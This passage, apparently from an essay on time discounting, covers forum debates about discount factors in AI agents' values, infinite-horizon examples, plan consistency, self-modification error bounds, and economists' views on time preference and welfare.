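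A pure time preference can also make an agent invest less in its own abilities. Suppose an upgrade takes away 10 units now and adds one unit at every later step. At γ = 0.95 the later units are worth 19 now, so the agent upgrades, but at γ = 0.9 they are worth only 9 and it doesn't. Impatience may therefore keep an agent short of computation, and an observer would then find both impatience and limited computation causing the same agent to neglect the future.

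### Tyler's advice to designers

Tyler, who had argued from chess that limited resources make agents short-sighted, concluded that designers should not write a discount into a machine's final values, the things it wants for their own sake. He said that agents already neglect the future because they may die, because they age, and because they can't predict or influence distant events very well. An agent with undiscounted values can work out how much each of these reasons matters now, given its abilities and circumstances, and adjust as its resources grow. If a discount were part of the agent's final values, it would stay the same and the agent would try to preserve it, as Hibbard proved for a constant γ.

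Another of his reasons for neglecting the future depends on resources. He thinks more about tomorrow than about the same day next year, partly because he will have time later to prepare for next year. An agent that had already worked everything out would not have this reason, because an extra year of thought would add nothing.

A chess program with a discount in its values could still search deeper as its computing power grew, so Tyler's further claim that it could never extend its prediction horizon is too strong. But what the program found at those depths would hardly affect its choice. At γ = 0.95 per ply, an event 100 plies away has a weight of 0.6 percent.

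His opponent didn't want designers to fix a number either, but thought that a discount could be part of what people value. Evolution may have produced human impatience as a rough way to cope with limits, but it is still a value for the person who has it. A machine that learned its values from people would then learn their discount, and would revise it if people came to live longer and discount less. Tyler answered that people build machines to do what they can't do themselves, and that nobody would stop a weather computer from forecasting three months ahead just because most people don't think that far ahead. But his example is about how far ahead a machine predicts, while his opponent was talking about how much weight the machine should give to predicted outcomes when it makes decisions.

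The stability that worried Tyler may also help a designer who wants a machine to leave the distant future alone. In another discussion on the forum, a commenter noted that a machine whose values discount the future exponentially would not make itself more patient, because patience would get it fewer results in the near term. Another commenter doubted that such a machine would last, because people would replace it if its discount didn't match what they wanted.

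### What remains after risks and limits

An observer using Tyler's test for a pure time preference looks for a discount that an agent's risks can't explain. The observer can also account for the agent's limits.

Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of dying at each step and sees 20 steps ahead. Without a pure time preference, it should give an outcome ten steps away a weight of 0.99^10, or 0.90. If the observer measures 0.54 instead, the unexplained factor of 0.60 is what a pure time preference with γ = 0.95 would produce. The agent gives no weight to outcomes more than 20 steps away, with or without such a preference, so the test works only within that range.

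The commenter who had objected to Tyler's first version of the test accepted this one, but it requires the observer to know a lot about the agent. Tyler pointed out that a motorcycle racer and a nun face different risks, so each needs a separate prediction. Limits are harder to measure than risks, and an observer who misjudges a limit will mistake its effects for a preference. If the observer wrongly thinks the short-sighted agent sees ten steps ahead, its choice of the 10 will look like impatience.

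### A go player who never stops taking lessons

Tyler's opponent wanted a discount in final values because an endless stream of undiscounted value can have an infinite total, and an agent can't choose between two options by comparing infinite totals.

He illustrated this with a man who plays go in a coffee shop and expects to do so forever. Each win adds one unit and each loss subtracts one. If the man plays slowly, each game takes an hour and he wins 70 percent of them, which gives him an average of 0.4 units per hour. If he plays quickly, each game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60 percent, which gives him 0.6. Quick play seems better, but comparing the totals can't show this because both are infinite.

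Now a professional offers him lessons. Each week of lessons costs 50 units, keeps him away from the coffee shop, and turns 1 percent of his remaining losses into wins. Suppose he plays quickly for 50 hours a week and so normally earns 30 units. The first week of lessons costs him 80 units altogether and adds 1.2 units to every later week, so it pays for itself after 67 weeks. Each further week of lessons adds slightly less than the one before, but it also pays for itself eventually. If he counts all later weeks equally, he always has a reason to take another week of lessons, so he never plays again and loses 50 units a week forever.

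With a discount, he stops at some point.

| Weekly γ | Value lost per year | Weeks of lessons | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 65% | 0 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 41% | 18 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 5% | 188 | 94% |
| 0.9999 | 0.5% | 409 | 99% |
| 1 | none | never stops | – |

Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only problems with a finite number of states. The go player can reach infinitely many levels of skill, so the best number of lessons keeps rising as γ approaches 1.

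### Choosing without a discount

The player could instead maximise his long-run average. He could then choose between playing slowly and quickly, since 0.6 units per hour is more than 0.4. But a single gain or loss, however large, does not change an average over endless time, so he would be indifferent between paying 50 units for a lesson and paying 50 million, and between accepting and refusing a gift of 1,000 units today. There is also no best time for him to stop taking lessons. Each extra week of lessons raises the average a little, so every finite number of weeks is worse than a larger one, but taking lessons forever gives an average of −50 units a week.

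Another rule, which economists call overtaking, ranks one plan above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule counts the gift of 1,000 units, but an agent following it would still choose one more week of lessons every time. It also leaves some plans unranked. For example, if one plan gives 1, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and another gives 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, the lead changes at every step and neither plan stays ahead.

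An agent's circumstances can also keep its totals finite. With a 0.1 percent chance of dying each week, which is about 5 percent a year, the go player would stop after 188 weeks of lessons even with no pure time preference. But an agent that can enlarge its resources may also get better at staying alive. If its yearly risk of death starts at 5 percent and halves every year, it has a 90 percent chance of never dying, and its expected total is infinite again.

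Lattimore and Hutter discuss a proposal to leave out discounting and treat any reason to prefer earlier rewards as part of the environment. For this to work, they require that the value an agent can still expect to collect shrink toward zero over time. The coffee shop doesn't meet that condition, because the games never end.

Tyler thought that infinite totals were no practical problem for agents that can barely predict ten years ahead. The universe may not last forever either, and he objected to discounting over years or centuries much more than over billions of years. His opponent replied that a rule an agent can compute should approximate the agent's real goal, so if that goal gives every option an infinite value, a good approximation will too.

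A very small discount would give each of them much of what they wanted. At a rate of one billionth a year, an outcome a million years away keeps 99.9 percent of its weight, and the go player stops after about 37 years of lessons. The rate is still arbitrary, and one ten times smaller would add more than four years of lessons. But the argument from infinite totals supports only some positive discount, and gives no reason to choose 5 percent a year over one billionth.

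### Keeping to a plan

An agent that lasts a long time also has to carry out its plans. Exponential weights ensure that it won't abandon them. Lattimore and Hutter extended a 1955 result by Strotz to discount functions that can change with the agent's age. They proved that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the relative weights of future dates never change. For example, if step 31 counts for 90 percent as much as step 30 when the agent is new, it must still count for 90 percent as much when step 30 arrives.

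When weights depend only on the delay, this condition forces them to be exponential. If two dates are now t and t + 1 steps away, the ratio of the later date's weight to the earlier one's is D(t+1)/D(t). After t steps, the same dates are zero and one step away, so the ratio is D(1)/D(0). The condition requires these ratios to be equal for every t, so the weight falls by the same proportion with each step of delay.

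Other curves can also be consistent if the agent ties them to fixed dates. In the earlier choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, an agent with hyperbolic weights and α = 0.2 waits for the $110 if it always measures delay from day 0, because its ranking of the two payments does not change when day 30 arrives. An agent that gives full weight to everything before a fixed end date, and none to anything after it, also keeps to its plans, but it needs to know the end date in advance.

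A window of fixed length that moves with the agent breaks the condition, because dates that had no weight get full weight when they enter the window. Suppose the go player adds up his winnings over the next 100 weeks without a discount. At first, his best plan is 12 weeks of lessons followed by 88 weeks of play. But after 12 weeks he again looks 100 weeks ahead, so more lessons seem worthwhile, and he takes 18 weeks of them in all. If he knew he would leave town after the first 100 weeks, he would take only 12.

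This change of plan does little damage, but the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example, which considers only the present step and the next, postpones its reward forever. It could do better by predicting its own behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter treat its later selves as players in a game, where each player chooses the action for one step. The agent gets 1/2 if it collects the reward at the first step and 2/3 if it collects at the second. If it knows that it will wait at the third step, then at the second step it must collect or get nothing within the two steps it considers. It foresees this at the first step, so it waits once and gets 2/3. The game also has a solution in which the agent collects 1/2 immediately. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity a further reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

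An agent whose weights on future rewards are nearly consistent loses little by changing its plans. An agent with γ = 0.95 that ignores everything more than 100 steps away is slightly inconsistent, because each newly visible step gets a little weight it didn't have before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Lattimore and Hutter's bound implies that the agent loses at most about 0.24 of a possible 20 units by changing its plans. Without a discount, each newly visible step gets full weight, and the bound gives no guarantee.

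If an agent with hyperbolic weights could rewrite itself, it would want to tie its present weights to fixed dates, which would make it consistent without making its weights exponential. The patient forecaster did not want to do this, because its reversals came from better information. In *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant suggests that a mathematically wrong preference is an error and not a value. Another answers that preference reversals aren't a mathematical contradiction, so they count against a discount function only if they are bad in themselves.

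Tyler's opponent used a principle of consistency over time to defend a positive discount. He held that people a century from now should value a life one year ahead of them as much as people today value a life next year. He rejected the stronger claim that a life next year and a life 101 years from now must have the same value today. He said this makes the discount exponential but doesn't require the rate to be zero. In fact, his principle only makes the weights depend on the delay, which hyperbolic weights also do. The weights have to be exponential only if the agent must also keep to its plans. A rate of zero meets both requirements too, so consistency gives no reason to discount.

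### Errors in choosing a new self

An agent that enlarges its resources by rewriting itself may make mistakes. Tětek and colleagues model an agent that can switch to a different program at any step and gets a reward between 0 and 1 each time. They call it an ε-optimizer if its choice is never worse than the best available one by more than ε, counting all later rewards with its discount factor. They prove that after t steps of possible self-modification, the agent's expected loss from then on can be as large as

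min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second quantity is the most the agent could ever earn. The first grows exponentially because a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) as much when the agent judges it from the start. Suppose γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, and the agent is considering a new program that will work perfectly for 104 steps and then earn nothing. Judged from the start, that failure is a loss of just under 0.1, so the agent may accept the program. When the failure comes, the agent loses all 20 units it could still have earned.

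With a heavier discount, the agent can deteriorate faster. At γ = 0.99, the loss can't become total until nearly 700 steps have passed. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim every such agent would do this badly. An agent that makes errors of the same size but can't modify itself never falls more than ε short.

The paper also covers agents that optimise perfectly but have a mistaken discount factor. Such an agent can lose a great deal. For example, an agent with γ = 0.95 prefers one unit at each of the next 14 steps to one unit at every step after those 14. If the correct factor is 0.99, the option it takes is worth 13 units and the other 87. But being able to rewrite itself doesn't add to this loss, because the agent has no reason to adopt a program that does worse by its own discount factor. The same is true of agents that optimise perfectly with slightly wrong beliefs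 or goals.

Both results are relevant to Tyler's advice. Tětek and colleagues note that designers who care about an agent's long-run performance may still add a discount, only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. The discount then lets the agent treat its later deterioration as unimportant. If the agent had a fixed lifetime and no discount, a later loss would count in full from the start, and the same reasoning would bound the expected loss at any later step by ε. Tětek and colleagues leave the undiscounted case to future work. Removing the discount would not by itself make an agent safe, though, because an agent with limited computation may be unable to keep its errors that small over a long life. The short-sighted agent has no discount, but it would accept a new program that failed after six steps.

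## Whether the neglect should be called discounting

The short-sighted agent in the last section ignored everything more than five steps ahead, though it had no preference against late rewards. Tyler would have called this discounting and his opponent would not have, even if they agreed about every choice the agent made. Late in their argument, Tyler remarked that it had turned into a "rather esoteric technical question" about what the term covers. That was largely true, but the choice of term matters because people who hear that an agent discounts the future usually assume it cares less about the future, and this affects what they predict and recommend.

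### A wide meaning and a narrow one

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" in the wide sense, which includes caring less about a later outcome because one's tastes will change. For example, a smoker who expects to quit by next year places little value on cigarettes she would receive then. She discounts the cigarettes in this sense, though she may have no time preference.

Tyler used the word even more broadly, applying it to a chess program that never reaches an event past its cut-off, because "rewards in the future get ignored". The definition from Frederick and colleagues may not cover this case. They have in mind factors that lower the expected utility of a consequence, and the program has no estimate of an event's utility if it never reaches the event. The patient forecaster fits their definition better, since it knows about the event and deliberately gives less weight to its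 own prediction of it.

The wide meaning lets an observer describe choices without guessing at their cause, but it can make patient people sound impatient. Ramsey (1928) points out in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* that someone who can borrow and lend freely must discount money at the rate of interest. At 5 percent, £100 now and £105 in a year are equally good to her, because she can exchange one for the other. Her discount rate for utility may be quite different, even zero.

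Tyler's opponent reserved the word "discounting" for preferences. He argued that how much an agent cares about the future must be settled before how it should act, because an agent needs a goal before it can decide which consequences are worth predicting. An agent has no reason to predict the next century if it doesn't care about it, but failing to predict it doesn't make the agent stop caring.

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, attributes the narrow idea to Jeremy Bentham, who held that the value of a future pleasure depends partly on how soon it comes. The philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested that Bentham may only have meant that nearer pleasures are usually more certain. Parfit answers that this reading would make Bentham's claim redundant, because Bentham separately tells us to consider how likely a pleasure is.

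The opponent was right that not predicting is different from not caring. He went too far in adding that an agent fails to predict because it is indifferent, since the effort of predicting can also be the reason. The version of Gabaix and Laibson's model in which an event has many parts shows this. Suppose a patient agent gains 100 units from each part it examines, and examining n parts of an event t steps away takes effort worth tn²/2. It does best to examine 100/t parts, which is 10 parts at ten steps and 2 at fifty. Now suppose an impatient agent needs effort of only n²/2 at any delay, but gains just 100/t from each part because it cares less about later events. It also does best to examine 100/t parts. Both agents leave the same number of parts unexamined, but if someone tells them about those parts, only the patient agent gives the event full weight.

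Another commenter in Tyler's discussion tried to end the dispute by defining utility to include any preference about timing. By that definition, 11 units are better than 10 whenever they arrive. The opponent accepted the definition but said he still had to decide whether clean water for a family in 2012 gave him more utility than clean water for a similar family in 2013, and he thought it did.

The term "as-if discounting" is a compromise, since it describes an agent's choices without attributing a preference to the agent. Gabaix and Laibson claim that discounting caused by poor foresight "does not have normative import", meaning that it doesn't show how much later outcomes matter for the agent's own good. This discounting would vanish if the agent were fully informed. But the term suits only neglect that looks like discounting. It fits badly when a forecaster overrates a dull event because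 such events are usually better, or when a chess program gives up a pawn to delay a loss by two plies.

### Mistake or preference in the older economists

Economists have had a similar argument about the term "time preference". According to Frederick and colleagues, Irving Fisher argued in 1930 that people are willing to trade later consumption for earlier consumption partly because of time preference and partly because an extra pound matters less to someone who is richer. Suppose someone spends £20,000 this year and £40,000 next year, and an extra pound is worth half as much to her when she spends twice as much. She would then take £1 now over £1.90 next year even if she had no time preference.

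Many economists disliked using "time preference" for both the pure preference and the effect of unequal consumption. In Fisher's framework, one can isolate the pure preference by looking at trades where consumption is the same in both years. An observer could likewise isolate it in an agent with limited computation by measuring the weight the agent gives to a later outcome when it understands the earlier and later outcomes equally well.

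*The Importance of Bohm-Bawerk's Theory of Capital* (Bernholz, 1993) lists three reasons Böhm-Bawerk gave for why interest rates are positive: people expect to have more goods later, they "systematically undervalue" their future wants, and slower methods of production yield more. Only the undervaluing suggests a mistake, and Böhm-Bawerk called his chapter on it "Underestimate of the Future". In *The Positive Theory of Capital*, he also explains that imagination matters because people can't feel future pleasures and pains now, so these can influence a choice only if people anticipate them.

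Imagination can fail in two ways. Someone may not realise how bad next year's toothache will be, or may know exactly how bad it will be and not be moved by it. Telling her how bad it will be corrects only the first failure. If she still cares less about the toothache only because it is a year away, she has a pure time preference, even if weak imagination is the cause.

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou (1920) wrote that the State should protect the future against "our irrational discounting", so he was willing to call a mistake discounting. To prove that the fault lies in how people see the future, he said that past pleasures seem smaller in the same way when people look back on them. This comparison proves less than he thought, because someone can remember last year's holiday perfectly and still care more about the next one.

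Ramsey's view is harder to classify. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", which suggests an attitude that people could give up, but he also said that it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", which suggests a defect. He may have meant people who know about later enjoyments but aren't moved by them.

Ramsey had once described such an attitude as his own. *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Dasgupta, 2023) quotes a talk he gave in 1925 to the Apostles, a private discussion society at Cambridge. Ramsey knew that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but he didn't much mind, because "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta considers that Ramsey may have changed his mind by 1928, or may have written more respectably for a journal. But he finds the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation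 entirely convincing, which is that Ramsey described his personal discount rate in the talk and the right rate for a whole society in the 1928 paper.

According to Frederick and colleagues, William Stanley Jevons and his son Herbert assumed that people care only about how they feel now, and save because they enjoy looking forward to what they will buy. If so, weak imagination need not involve any mistake. Suppose a meal tonight would give a woman and her brother 5 units of pleasure each. If they saved the money for a holiday instead, looking forward to it would give her 8 units but him only 3. She therefore saves while he buys the meal, and neither has miscalculated.

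### Zero weight or no weight

Whether Tyler's chess program gives zero weight to the rewards it ignores depends on what "weight" means. If weight means how strongly choices respond to an outcome, an event past the cut-off has zero weight whenever the program's evaluation doesn't reflect it. If weight means how much the outcome counts toward the program's goal, a late win has the same weight as an early one. It is also natural to say that the program hasn't given the event any weight, because it never compared the event with anything. Similarly, a cashier who forgets to scan a bottle of wine hasn't decided to give it away, even though the bill is the same as if the wine were free.

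The difference becomes visible when the event comes to the agent's attention. An agent that has already judged the outcome worthless will carry on as before, but one that had never considered it must now judge it for the first time. Its earlier choices are a poor guide to that judgment, and it might even discount the outcome.

An unexamined outcome can also add to an estimate without influencing the choice. This happened when the patient forecaster assumed an average value for the parts of an event it skipped. Those parts had zero weight, since improving them would not have changed the choice, but the forecaster didn't treat them as worthless.

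### If choices define preferences

Some economists define an agent's preferences as whatever its choices reveal. By that definition, an agent that always takes the earlier reward prefers it and has no hidden patience. The social scientist who fitted a discount function to the patient forecaster's choices would therefore have made no mistake.

An observer who sees only agents' choices can distinguish many computational limits from preferences by offering other kinds of choice. Suppose two agents, one impatient and one patient, can each take 8 units now or wait ten steps for a reward that will turn out to be worth 14. The impatient agent knows this but halves the value of anything that late, so it values the reward at 7. The patient agent knows only that the reward is equally likely to be worth 0 or 14, so it also values the reward at 7. Both agents therefore take the 8 units now.

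Suppose someone offers to sell them a report that gives the size of the reward before they choose. With the report, the patient agent expects to get 14 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 11, so it will pay up to 3 units for it. The impatient agent will pay nothing, even if it doesn't know the size of the reward, because 14 late units are never worth more to it than 8 immediate ones.

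This method fails for a short-sighted agent that has never noticed a missed reward, because that agent wouldn't buy the report either. To find out whether it wants the later reward, an observer has to tell it about the reward and see what it does. A strict defender of revealed preference can reply that this only shows what the agent prefers once it is informed, not what it prefers now. That reply is consistent, but the observer would still need to know which preferences will change with information, and that is the distinction between neglect and discounting in other words.

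The opposite danger is explaining away too many choices as errors. Sugden (2020) discusses an early case in David Hume, who said that people switch from a larger, later option to a smaller, sooner one because they have far-sighted "true" preferences but make short-sighted errors. But in Hume's general theory of the mind, rationality doesn't apply to choices at all, so it is hard to see what the error is.

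An observer who can dismiss any choice that doesn't fit as an error can attribute almost any preference to anyone. Frederick and colleagues note that people whose choices depart from the standard discounting model don't generally regard those choices as mistakes. So an observer who says someone has made a mistake about the future should be able to name a fact or calculation that would change that person's mind.

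### Limits that turn into values

Limited computation can also shape what an agent wants. Suppose an animal's ancestors predicted events ten steps away so poorly that those predictions warranted only half weight. Evolution might have given them a simple rule of halving the value of anything that far off, because the rule takes less computation than judging each prediction. The animal would then halve the value of a reward ten steps away even if it foresaw the reward perfectly. If its predictions were as noisy as its ancestors' and it also allowed for that noise, it would give the reward a weight of one quarter, correcting for the same noise twice.

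Tyler accepted that natural selection could have made animals that discount for its own sake, though he thought his own discounting was entirely a response to circumstances. His opponent seems right that such impatience is still a value. People really do like sugar, even though they probably evolved to like it because sweet food helped their ancestors survive.

Habits are harder to classify. A girl whose parents often break their promises may learn to take whatever is available immediately. Suppose that as an adult she deals only with reliable people, and her extra impatience halves every ten years. Her preference would look stable in a month-long experiment, but over thirty years she would lose seven-eighths of the extra impatience, as if she had been slow to revise a belief. If she learns where the habit came from and wants to be rid of it, it resembles a limit more than a value.

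Something similar can happen to a machine. An engineer might set a planner's discount factor to 0.5 because the planner has little data, and others might copy the program without knowing the reason. If the copies can't raise the factor as they gather data, they will behave exactly as if their designers had wanted impatient machines.

### Predictions and advice

If an agent neglects the future because its computation or information is limited, the amount of neglect should vary with those limits and with the kind of decision. Someone who knows a lot about pensions and little about diets should seem more patient about retirement than about health. Gabaix and Laibson cite studies that found only weak correlations between the discount rates people show in different kinds of decision. They also cite one in which people were more patient when the researchers described a choice about money as an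 investment.

Their model predicts these findings, but preferences could explain them too. Someone may really care more about future health than future income. Imprecise measurements would also weaken the correlations.

The right advice depends on the cause as well. Suppose a client saves nothing for old age. If she doesn't know how fast savings grow, an adviser can show her. If she wants to save but expects to give in to temptation on payday, an automatic transfer will help more than explaining compound interest. But if she understands all this and cares less about her old age than about the present, the adviser has no mistake to correct.

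Information sometimes changes what people do. Gabaix and Laibson report that when researchers taught older American workers how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later, labour supply rose by four percentage points over the next year. They also give the example of an employee who thinks of a raise only as extra short-run income, although later salaries will build on it. Over 20 years, a raise of $1,000 a year is worth at least $20,000 if it carries over into later salaries.

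*Future Imperfect* distinguishes between means-related and ends-related paternalism. Correcting the client's arithmetic helps her reach her own ends, while pressuring her to care more about old age would be an attempt to change them. But *Future Imperfect* points out that people make many judgements they might regard as failures. A government therefore needs a further reason to intervene, even when it is sure that people have made a mistake.

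### Judgements of welfare

A savings programme illustrates Gabaix and Laibson's claim about normative import. Suppose it takes 10 units from each member now and returns 15 in ten years, and people choose as if outcomes ten years away had half the weight of present ones. If that weight reflects their preferences, the later benefit counts for 7.5 and the programme makes them worse off by their own standards. If the weight comes entirely from poor foresight, the benefit counts for 15 and the programme is worthwhile.

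The claim is sound within Gabaix and Laibson's model, because they assume that the agent is perfectly patient. Applying it to real people requires evidence of how much of the neglect would vanish with better information, since they themselves say that poor foresight exists alongside ordinary discounting. If full information raised the weight only to 0.6, the later benefit would count for 9, and the programme would still not be worthwhile.

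Gabaix and Laibson note that thinking less about distant events can be the best use of limited effort, so people should not necessarily think harder about the future. If working out what the programme offers takes effort worth 6 units, a member who does so uses more effort than the 5 units she stands to gain are worth. It may still make sense for one adviser to work it out for thousands of people. A government that wants to know how many people will join voluntarily must use the weight of one half, whatever its cause.

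Governments face the same problem when they choose a discount rate for public spending. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes an argument that democratic governments should follow their citizens' preferences, and so discount the future as citizens do in private decisions. This assumes that private discounting expresses what citizens want. If some of it comes from poor foresight, a government that copies it will repeat their mistakes. (The same work describes a rival argument, that public investments should earn as much as private ones, which doesn't depend on why citizens discount.)

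A good deal of money can turn on this. Ramsey found that when the interest rate and the discount rate for utility are both constant, the share of income that people should save depends on the ratio between the two rates. For a family that lives off its investments, and whose utility rises with the logarithm of its spending, the share is

1 − (discount rate/interest rate)

Suppose investments earn 4 percent and the family's choices imply a discount rate of 3 percent. If the whole 3 percent is a preference, the family should save a quarter of its income. If only 1 percentage point is a preference and the other 2 come from poor foresight, it should save three quarters. In Ramsey's illustration, which uses a different measure of utility and no discount, a family with £500 a year saves about £300. He admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

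People who foresaw everything might still leave too little for later generations. Better foresight would not remove "our preference for ourselves over our descendants", which Pigou listed separately from irrational discounting. He thought the government had a duty to protect natural resources on behalf of people not yet born, who have no say in how much the living save.
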